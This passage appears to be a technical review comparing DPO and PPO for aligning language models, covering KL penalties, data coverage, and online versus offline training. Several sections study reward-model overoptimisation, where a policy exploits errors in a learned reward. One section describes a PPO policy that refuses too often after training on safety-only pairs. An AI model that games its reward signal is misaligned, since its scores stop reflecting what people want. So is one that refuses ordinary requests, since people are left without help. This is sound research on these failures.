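The KL penalty does protect against small errors in the reward. Suppose the reference model gives the third response a probability of 0.001 and the first about 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reward model mistakenly scores the third response 0.5 higher than the first, PPO's best policy makes it 0.3 times as likely as the first. If the error is 1 instead of 0.5, the third response becomes 44 times as likely as the first.

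The same paper reports a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses to each, where the preference pairs covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses outside the pairs, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy. The simulation is better evidence of a difference between the methods than the theorem is, because the reference model gave the response that DPO made more likely a probability well above zero.

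### Matching the starting model to the safety data

If DPO struggles because the pairs differ from what the model would write, bringing the two closer should help. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* tested this on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from the PKU-SafeRLHF team. The researchers preferred the safer response in each pair, or the more helpful one if both were safe.

The experiments started from Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Further fine-tuning on the safe responses in SafeRLHF produced a starting model matched to that dataset. Separate models released with the dataset scored the results, and helpfulness was measured relative to Beaver, the dataset creators' policy.

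| Method | Starting model | Preference pairs | Helpfulness | Safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Alpaca | None | −2.62 | 41.6 |
| DPO | Alpaca | All | −4.19 | 55.4 |
| DPO | Matched | All | −1.62 | 71.8 |
| DPO | Matched | Without pairs where both are unsafe | 2.46 | 80.8 |
| DPO | Matched | Only safe against unsafe | −2.86 | 95.8 |
| PPO | Alpaca | All | 1.69 | 99.5 |
| PPO | Matched | All | 4.47 | 99.6 |

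Matching the starting model raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. PPO had almost no room to improve on safety, but it became more helpful.

Some of DPO's gain probably came from imitating safe answers rather than from better coverage. The paper's main results include an SFT model with a safety rate of 52.1%. This is probably the matched model, in which case 10.5 of the 16.4 points were gained before DPO began.

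The choice of pairs mattered more than the starting model. Keeping only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe response raised DPO's safety rate by another 24 points. This may explain why Janiak and colleagues, whose safety pairs were all of this kind, got a much safer DPO policy.

PPO did worse than DPO on the filtered pairs. Its safety rate fell to 94.9% and its helpfulness to −8.04, because it often refused to answer. None of the remaining pairs rewarded helpfulness, so the reward model had learned only that refusing is safe. PPO's lead on this dataset therefore depends on having pairs that reward both safety and helpfulness.

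### Dialogue and code

The same paper trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. A separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave PPO's replies an average score of 0.718, DPO's 0.611 and the SFT model's 0.532. GPT-4 also compared PPO's and DPO's replies to 100 prompts, judging each pair in both orders, with conflicting verdicts counted as ties. PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and 28 were ties, which gives PPO a lead of only about 1.4 standard errors.

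A more direct test of coverage used only the helpfulness subset of the preference data. PPO's score fell to 0.602 and DPO's to 0.544. PPO kept 38% of its improvement over the SFT model, while DPO kept about 14%. Both methods need broad data, but DPO seems to lose more of its benefit when the data are narrow.

The largest differences were on programming problems. On the competition problems in CodeContest, the SFT version of the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of the test set. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to zero and produced a policy that wrote many meaningless fragments of code. Each policy could generate 1,000 programs per problem, try them on public tests and submit ten.

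DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, many of which the model might never have written. PPO learned from the model's own programs and was rewarded based on test results, so it had no learned reward model to exploit. An iterative version of DPO, which also used tests to label the model's own programs, solved only 3.2%, so unfamiliar training programs can't be DPO's only problem on this task.

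The starting model mattered here too. On APPS, another set of programming problems, DPO averaged 0.24% when it started from the 13-billion-parameter pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from a fine-tuned one. PPO averaged 13.8% and 15.1% from the same two starting points, so it depended much less on fine-tuning.

### What made PPO work

The paper also shows how easily PPO can look bad. It starts with a basic version that uses a batch of 64 samples, then adds three changes one at a time.

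| Training | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory (%) | APPS, competition (%) | CodeContest, 1,000 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| With a large batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| With an averaged reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

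Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch, usually to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The size of an update then depends less on the scale of the reward, which was 10 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. Basic PPO had halved the score on introductory APPS problems, and adding normalisation more than doubled it. A larger batch (512 by default) makes each update less erratic because it averages over more samples.

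The last change slowly moves the reference model's weights towards the policy's, using a running average. The KL penalty then keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself instead of the original SFT model. This weakens the protection that the paper's theory relies on, but it improved the results on code, probably because test results are an almost perfect reward and drifting towards bad programs would have earned the policy little extra reward. On dialogue, where the reward was learned, the change added only 0.002.

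None of these changes mattered much for dialogue, so a developer who tuned PPO on chat data could conclude they are unnecessary and then get poor results on a harder task.

### How much coverage each method needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a more careful account of why DPO needs broader data. They define coverage by how much more likely a policy can make a response than the reference model does. The data cover a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

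$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \le C$$

If the preference pairs come from the reference model, they will almost never include a response that the model almost never writes. Global coverage requires that no possible policy be more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model to write any given response. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

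Song and colleagues prove that if a learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference model, DPO and RLHF both fall short of the best policy by at most a fixed multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. $C$ has to be the global constant for DPO, but the local constant is enough for RLHF if the reward model's scores are bounded, because bounded scores keep the best policy near the reference model.

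The global constant $C$ is enormous for a language model. With $10^{245}$ possible summaries, at least one must have a probability of $10^{-245}$ or less under the reference model. To cover a policy that always wrote that summary, $C$ would have to be at least $10^{245}$, which makes DPO's guarantee useless in practice.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, RLHF's best policy can raise the probability of any response by a factor of at most $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. This bound is far tighter than $10^{245}$, but still much too loose to predict a win rate. Local coverage can also be poor, because a policy with a modest average KL can make a few responses vastly more likely.

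Their argument that DPO needs global coverage uses another example with three responses, where the reference model gives the third response zero probability. They criticise the example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* for allowing DPO's implicit reward to be arbitrarily wrong. In their own example, the implicit reward is almost exactly right on the two rated responses.

Suppose it is 0.01 too low on both responses and $\beta$ is 0.1. The policy then gives each of them $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. Since the reference model never writes that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's objective is minus infinity.

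The penalty is again infinite because the reference model gives the third response zero probability. If that probability were one in a million, moving 9.5% of the policy's probability to the response would add about 1.1 nats to the KL, which would lower the objective by 0.11. The example is more useful for showing that a tiny error in the implicit reward can move a noticeable amount of probability, because DPO divides that error by $\beta$.

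These guarantees also apply only to prompts like those in training. PPO's better control over unrated responses to Reddit posts may carry over to news articles, but that doesn't follow from this theory.

### DPO with a KL penalty on its own samples

If DPO is weak because it doesn't control the KL on the policy's own responses, adding that control should help. Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which uses the ordinary DPO loss on the preference pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy. HyPO doesn't need a reward model or labels for those samples. They tested it on TL;DR with Pythia models and three seeds, using GPT-4 as the judge.

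| Model size | Method | Win rate (%) | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO had a higher win rate and a lower KL than DPO at both model sizes. The larger model's gain clearly exceeds the variation between seeds, while the smaller model's gain is about two standard errors. HyPO also drifted less than DPO when the researchers trained the larger model for five passes over the data.

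PPO in the REBEL experiments, whose setup Song and colleagues mostly followed, still did better than HyPO did here. At the larger model size, even the REBEL study's plain DPO policy had a higher win rate than HyPO, so some of HyPO's improvement may come from starting with a weak DPO baseline.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's shortfall suggests their theory is incomplete, and that a learned reward model might generalise better. That fits the accuracy comparisons in which separate reward models usually scored higher on new pairs.

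### When chosen responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. This sounds like a failure, but some of it is unavoidable. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so those responses resemble its own samples. The average log-ratio on such samples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

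which can't be positive. As soon as the policy moves away from the reference model, responses like these must lose log-probability on average. In TL;DR experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first rose as the chosen summaries became less likely, and then fell.

A drop in a response's probability can also be correct. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses and two features. The first response has only feature A, the second has half of each, and the third has only feature B. The printed reward weights are 10 for A and 1 for B, which would make the first response the best and contradict the paper's conclusion. Swapping the weights gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, which makes the third response the best and fits the conclusion.

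Suppose people compare only the first two responses and the reference model gives all three the same probability. A policy that uses these features learns from the comparisons that B is better than A, so it favours the third response even though that response has no label. With $\beta$ at 1, the third response's probability rises from 33% to 98.9%, while the second's falls to 1.1% and the first's almost to zero. Both compared responses lose probability because the best response was missing from the data.

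A simulation with 100 responses and 16 features gave the same result for DPO and reinforcement learning. But when the policy treated each response as unrelated to the others, DPO raised the probability of unrated responses regardless of their quality. A fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, because the responses that replace them may be better or worse, and someone has to sample and judge them to find out.

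### How PPO exploits a reward model

The reward model also has to extrapolate to unrated responses. Zeng and colleagues point out that preference data generally don't determine a unique reward function. PPO then pushes the policy towards the responses that score highest, even when those scores are wrong.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from optimising a policy too far against a reward model. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models with PPO or best-of-$N$ sampling and scored the results with the gold model.

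The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For PPO, with $d$ as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, the gold score's gain was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far. Since KL is $d$ squared, a policy with about 7.4 times the KL of the best one would be no better than the starting policy, if the formula holds that far.

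Larger reward models and more preference data delayed the decline or made it milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. A larger policy didn't over-optimise more, although it improved less from optimisation.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model might keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length stops improving them.

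At any given KL, policies trained with the KL penalty had about the same gold score as policies trained without it, so the penalty had an effect like stopping training early. This weakens the argument that the KL penalty makes PPO inherently safer than DPO. The researchers warn that the finding may depend on their PPO settings, which were mostly defaults.

The gold model was also a neural network of the same general type as the models it trained, so its preferences may have been easier to learn than people's. But Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same pattern with human labellers.

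### The same decline in DPO

DPO policies have no separate reward model to exploit, but they can also get worse with further training. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$. They used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with the human-written references.

Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. Many policies with a weak KL constraint reached their best checkpoint after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model drifted furthest, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO or SLiC, especially at the largest model size.

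The formula from the 2022 study of PPO also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. This is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because a quadratic in the square root of KL fitted roughly as well. But both methods clearly show a peak followed by a decline.

Length explains some of the decline. The 1-billion-parameter model's implicit reward followed length much more closely than the larger models' rewards did. A length penalty changed when the decline occurred but didn't prevent it.

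Some comparisons between DPO and PPO may be less fair than they appear, because researchers often train DPO for one full pass over the data and then test the final policy. If the best policy came a quarter of the way through, the final one is already over-optimised. DPO's KL of 64 at the larger size in the REBEL experiments may be an example. Researchers often choose PPO checkpoints by validation score, so they should choose DPO checkpoints the same way.

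### Telling the two failures apart

PPO fails when the reward model scores some responses too highly and training makes the policy produce more of them. These responses therefore often share a recognisable feature, such as excessive length or the missing spaces in Huang and colleagues' summaries. A developer can collect human labels on such responses and retrain the reward model.

DPO can fail even when its implicit reward is nearly right on every rated response. The training loss doesn't depend on which other responses gain the probability that rated responses lose, so the policy's output can be incoherent, like the meaningless code on CodeContest. There may be no single mistake to correct. The developer can sample from the policy and label its responses, but standard DPO doesn't include that step.

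Neither failure shows up in the usual training measurements. Under PPO, the reward-model score keeps rising while quality falls. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found little relation between the win rate and either the loss or the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both. Detecting either failure requires a judge that was not used in training.

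It is hard to say which method over-optimises more, because comparing them at the same KL divergence from the reference model may not be a fair test. In the REBEL experiments, PPO won more comparisons than DPO at nearly equal KL. But Gao and colleagues found that PPO moved much further in KL than best-of-$N$ for the same improvement, and they warn against using KL to compare how hard different methods optimise.

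### Setting limits and using cautious rewards

The simplest remedy is to stop sooner, which raises the question of how far a policy can safely move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that uses $M$ comparisons and stays within a KL of $K$ can improve the average reward by at most

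$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and picking the best of a larger group brings smaller and smaller gains. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further can't raise the maximum gain but can still exploit errors in the reward.

The KL that the data can support grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs, so extra data adds little. If we set $p$ to 1 and ignore the small constants, the 64,832 TL;DR pairs support a KL of about 11 nats. Ten times as many pairs would raise the KL to 13.4 nats and increase the possible gain by only 10%.

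To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They measured the best true reward each of these smaller models could achieve on 128 new prompts. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the results well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest model, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well.

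Developers shouldn't treat 11 nats as a limit for PPO or DPO. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model without training any policies, and PPO typically uses much more KL for the same gain. The experiments also used no human labels. The safer conclusion is that the KL limit should grow slowly with the amount of preference data.

Another remedy is to lower the reward for responses that the data cover poorly. A developer can train several reward models and give a response a lower score when they disagree about it, or subtract an estimate of uncertainty from its score. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which such methods reduced over-optimisation. In theory, a sufficiently pessimistic method needs data that cover only the best policy, but Song and colleagues note that the algorithm with this guarantee requires too much computation to run on language models.

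DPO has no separate score to adjust, so remedies have to change the pairs, the loss or the reference model. *CompassDPO* and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, the 2026 methods described earlier, make such changes, but neither result shows whether better control of unrated responses caused the gain in safety.

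## Fresh samples and unlabelled prompts

In a typical comparison, PPO differs from DPO in three ways. PPO uses a separate reward model, trains on responses that the policy has just generated, and can train on prompts for which nobody has compared responses. Standard DPO does none of this. If PPO does better on new inputs, any of these differences could be the reason.

| Method | Separate reward model | Fresh samples from the policy | Prompts without preference labels |
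|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | No | No |
| Online DPO with an AI annotator | No, another language model picks the winner | Yes, at every step | Possible |
| Iterative DPO with a reward model | Yes | Yes, usually in rounds | Possible |
| PPO | Yes | Yes, at every step | Possible |

Researchers use these names loosely, and some, including Swamy and colleagues, also say "online DPO" when a reward model labels the fresh pairs. "Possible" means that a method can use unlabelled prompts, though not every experiment does. The PPO policy in the 2023 news test trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts, while Ivison and colleagues gave PPO only the prompts from the preference pairs.

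If iterative DPO and PPO use the same reward model and prompts, they differ mainly in how they update the policy. Comparing offline DPO with iterative DPO measures the combined effect of the reward model and the fresh samples.

### New responses and new prompts

Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, separated the effect of new responses from the effect of new prompts by comparing DPO with two versions of training a policy against a reward model. In the basic version, the policy trains on its own responses to the labelled prompts. The extended version uses a larger set of unlabelled prompts.

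Their theory bounds how far each policy's average reward can fall below the best possible. Let $\varepsilon_r$ be the largest error in the learned reward, $\varepsilon_x$ the error from using a finite sample of prompts, and $\varepsilon_y$ the error from using a finite sample of responses. The bounds are

$$\text{reward-model training: } 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_x \qquad\quad \text{DPO: } 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_x + 2\varepsilon_y$$

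Extra prompts reduce $\varepsilon_x$. The bound is helpful for listing the errors but is a weak argument against DPO, because a larger upper bound doesn't imply a larger error. The proof also sets $\beta$ to zero, where the real DPO loss is a constant, and replaces DPO with a method that maximises the learned reward over the two labelled responses.

The experiments are more informative, although they involve no language models. In each problem, the policy takes a numerical prompt and picks one of a fixed set of responses. The simpler problem has four responses and 20 preference pairs, and the reward is a weighted sum of two features. The harder one has ten responses, 50 pairs and neural networks for both the reward model and the policy. The table shows how far each policy's true reward fell below the best possible, so lower is better. The last column gives results with ten unlabelled prompts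 for every preference pair.

| Problem | DPO | Reward model, labelled prompts | Reward model, extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, shared by policy and reward model | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Two features, different for the policy | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

New responses accounted for most of the improvement over DPO in the two simpler cases. With neural networks, the extra prompts helped slightly more than the new responses. Two unlabelled prompts per pair produced most of that gain (0.197), and adding more helped little.

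The result with shared features is puzzling. The policy and the reward model can express the same rewards there, so all three methods should end at the same policy, by the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved. They probably differ because training stopped early. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the best policy's weights are 100 times the reward model's, so gradient ascent has to change the weights a lot to reach them. This row therefore probably measures how fast each method trains rather than what it can learn from the data.

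When the policy had different features, it could not represent the best policy. RLHF's advantage in that case fits Shi and colleagues' analysis of weak policy networks. The neural networks also differed in structure, since the reward model took the prompt and response together as input, while the policy took only the prompt. Developers of language models often build the reward model and the policy from the same network, so extra prompts could benefit them less.

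Li and colleagues drew the extra prompts from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Their results are therefore a reason to expect that a policy trained on more Reddit posts will do better on new Reddit posts, but they are much weaker evidence about its performance on news articles.

### Can DPO label its own responses?

Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy could make good use of unlabelled prompts by labelling its own responses. The policy would write two responses to each prompt, score them with its implicit reward, and train on the resulting preference pair.

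A policy probably gains little from training on labels it generates from its own implicit reward. Suppose the implicit reward is 0.5 higher for one response than for the other, which corresponds to a 62% chance of winning. If the policy labels that response the winner 62% of the time, the expected gradient of the DPO loss is zero, because the policy's predictions already match the labels. If it always labels the higher-scoring response the winner, training widens the lead. Self-labelling can strengthen the policy's existing preferences, but it adds no new information about what people want. A separate reward model may rank the responses to a new prompt differently, so its labels can correct the policy.

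The policy's scores may also be inaccurate on its own responses, which are the ones that matter. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that policies ranked pairs of their own responses no better than chance. Those policies were small and were trained with IPO instead of DPO.

Self-labelling helped a little in Lin and colleagues' test on new prompts, but labels from a separate reward model helped more. *SAIL* extends self-labelling by using the equivalence between rewards and policies to generate new samples and refine the policy as it trains. Labels can also come from a stronger model, as they did for Karouzos and colleagues' synthetic news data, but this adds the stronger model's knowledge as well as the new prompts.

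### Online DPO with an AI annotator

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used a language model to label fresh samples for DPO. At each step, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, and the annotator model chooses between them, processing the pair in both orders to reduce position bias. An ordinary DPO step then updates the policy on the new pair.

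The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of three sizes of a Google model, and the main annotator was PaLM 2-L, the largest. The prompts came from the existing preference datasets, so the experiment added fresh samples but no new prompts. Offline DPO trained on the original human preferences.

On TL;DR, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 training steps, while online DPO's kept rising. When people compared summaries from the best checkpoint of each, online DPO won 63.7% of comparisons, tied 28.6% and lost 7.7%. These percentages would fit 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses in 91 comparisons, a small sample but a very lopsided result. The online versions of IPO and SLiC beat their offline versions by similar margins.

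People also chose the best of four summaries, one each from online DPO, offline DPO, RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains its reward model on an AI annotator's labels. They picked online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and called the rest ties. Online DPO's summaries were longer, but they also scored higher than the others at equal length.

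Fresh samples alone don't seem to explain this, because RLHF and RLAIF used them too. RLHF did no better than offline DPO trained on the same human preferences. Annotator size had a much clearer effect. The table gives online DPO's win rate on TL;DR, as judged by Gemini Pro.

| Annotator | Against SFT (%) | Against offline DPO (%) | Against RLAIF (%) | Against RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3 | 35.8 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
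| PaLM 2-S | 86.9 | 46.7 | 52.5 | 63.9 |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 87.5 |

Online DPO lost to offline DPO unless it had the largest annotator. Fresh samples labelled by a model the size of the policy were less useful than old samples labelled by humans, at least on this task. Fresh samples did better on a dialogue task about helpfulness, where a PaLM 2-S policy with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as its annotator beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time.

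*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2024) attributes nearly all the gains from reinforcement learning in AI-feedback pipelines to the use of a weaker model to write the supervised training data than to provide the feedback. Supervised fine-tuning on the stronger model's responses did better than the existing pipelines. This is another reason for caution, and Guo and colleagues' comparison would be easier to interpret if it included a policy fine-tuned on PaLM 2-L's summaries, or one trained by offline DPO on pairs that PaLM 2-L had labelled.

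A strong annotator wasn't enough either, since RLAIF also used PaLM 2-L. In RLAIF, though, a reward model learned from PaLM 2-L's labels before reinforcement learning began, and then had to score responses from a policy that kept changing. When Guo and colleagues trained online DPO with that reward model, the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with one trained by online DPO using PaLM 2-L's labels directly. The best results came from having a strong annotator judge the policy's current responses.

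People could hardly score the policy's samples themselves, because its behaviour changed visibly only after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples. That is about four times the number of human-labelled pairs for TL;DR.

### Why fresh samples help

Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of fresh samples more cleanly by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. They took four preference datasets, including the TL;DR comparisons, and relabelled all the pairs with an 11-billion-parameter model that stood in for human raters. They trained the offline policy on these pairs. For online IPO, they trained a separate preference model on the same pairs and used it to label the policy's fresh samples. The policy and this preference model each had 770 million parameters.

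Online IPO generally had a higher win rate than offline IPO at the same KL from the SFT model, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was largest on summarisation and helpfulness. Online IPO did better even though offline IPO's labels came directly from the large model that also judged the results, and the researchers tried many settings for offline IPO but only one for online IPO. However, they tested every policy on training prompts, so the experiment can't show whether fresh samples improve generalisation to new prompts.

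They then tested five explanations for the gap. One was that online training covers more varied responses. To check this, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and used them to train an offline policy. This policy was trained on the same responses and labels as the online policy, but on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. It came close to online training only on Chatbot Arena.

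If training had reached an exact optimum, the order of the pairs wouldn't have mattered. The result therefore suggests that the path of training matters, which the coverage theory leaves out. Early in an online run, the policy learns from responses close to its own, and later pairs change along with it. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples apparently don't have to be perfectly fresh.

Coverage may still explain part of the gap. When Tang and colleagues used a loss that only imitates the better of two responses, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With IPO, increasing the policy's size to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between shuffled and online training on two of three tasks. If this trend continues, coverage would matter more for larger models than the main experiment suggests.

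Another explanation was that the offline responses were too poor to learn from. The researchers replaced them with much better responses from the finished online policy, but offline training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the SFT model.

They also asked whether offline policies do worse because they rank responses less accurately. The separate preference model was more accurate. But among offline policies, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate, and the online policies wrote better responses even though they ranked less than half of the original pairs correctly.

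The remaining explanations were the type of loss and the size of the policy. With the imitation loss, online training still outperformed offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. Larger policies narrowed the gap between online training and ordinary offline training, but slowly.

Including at least one response from the SFT model in each pair helped offline training. The policy seems to learn less from a pair of excellent responses that it would almost never write than from a pair that includes one of its own.

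### Choosing the pairs

*WPO* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It gives more weight to existing pairs whose responses the current policy is likely to write, which makes old data act more like fresh data. Its best results came from combining existing pairs with fresh ones, and freshness mattered more for the rejected responses than for the preferred ones. This makes sense because lowering the probability of a bad response only improves the policy if the policy was likely to write it.

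Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse a single step of DPO training. To a first approximation, and leaving out a factor for how sensitive the network is, the implicit reward of a response $y$ changes in proportion to

$$p(x,y)\,\big[P_{\text{true}}(y \text{ wins}) - P_\theta(y \text{ wins})\big]$$

where $p(x,y)$ is how often the response appears in the data, and the probabilities are its true and predicted chances of beating the responses it meets there. Suppose a summary wins 70% of its comparisons. If the policy predicts 50%, the step makes the summary more likely, and if the policy predicts 90%, the step makes it less likely.

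Fresh sampling changes $p(x,y)$. Responses that the policy generates often also appear often in the fresh pairs, so any error in their predicted win rates affects training more. An offline dataset may not contain those responses at all.

The formula treats each response separately, but a language model doesn't. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the winner also became more likely. With many pairs, these side effects added up, and many of the winning responses became less likely.

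Their theory also implies that adding more high-quality responses to the data should help, which seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' failed attempt to train on better responses. They could both be right if a good response helps only when the reference model has a reasonable chance of writing it. Online training meets this condition gradually, since the policy's own responses improve as it learns.

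The online DPO procedure that Kim and colleagues describe also replaces the reference model with the latest policy after each round. This has a side effect that can make comparisons with PPO unfair. If every round reaches its optimum for the same reward $r$, the policy after $T$ rounds is

$$\pi_T(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

This is the optimum of a single round with $\beta$ divided by $T$. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore allow the policy to move as far as one round at $\beta \approx 0.033$. If PPO keeps its original reference model and the same $\beta$, it is more tightly constrained.

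Online reinforcement learning can benefit from old responses too. PPO stops using the labelled responses once the reward model is trained. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) instead restarts the policy from partial responses in the preference data and trains it to finish them. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's responses to those of both PPO and DPO on TL;DR and on Anthropic's dialogue data.

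### Comparisons with matched samples and prompts

When DPO also gets fresh samples and a reward model, the gap between it and reinforcement learning is smaller and less consistent. In the REBEL experiments on TL;DR, iterative DPO trailed PPO by less than 5 points at both model sizes, which was at most half of offline DPO's deficit.

Guo and colleagues, however, found that their online DPO policy beat RLAIF even when both used the same reward model, though they don't say by how much. Spangher and colleagues also ranked online DPO above PPO. These results make it hard to attribute the remaining few points to how PPO updates the policy.

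In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO had a small average lead over offline DPO when both used the same prompts. This is some evidence that a reward model and fresh samples together can bring only a small benefit on unfamiliar tasks.

The experiments on news articles fit this pattern less well. In 2023, PPO had all three advantages and still did worse than offline DPO, which is another sign that the PPO policy was weak. Karouzos and colleagues compared offline DPO with PPO and GRPO but didn't include online DPO, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of the algorithm.

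The matched comparisons above all tested policies on prompts from the same sources as the training data, so they don't fill this gap. A direct test would fit one reward model to the Reddit preferences and use it for both iterative DPO and PPO, first with Reddit posts as prompts and then with unlabelled news articles added. Any gain from the articles would depend on how accurately the reward model, trained only on Reddit data, scored news summaries.
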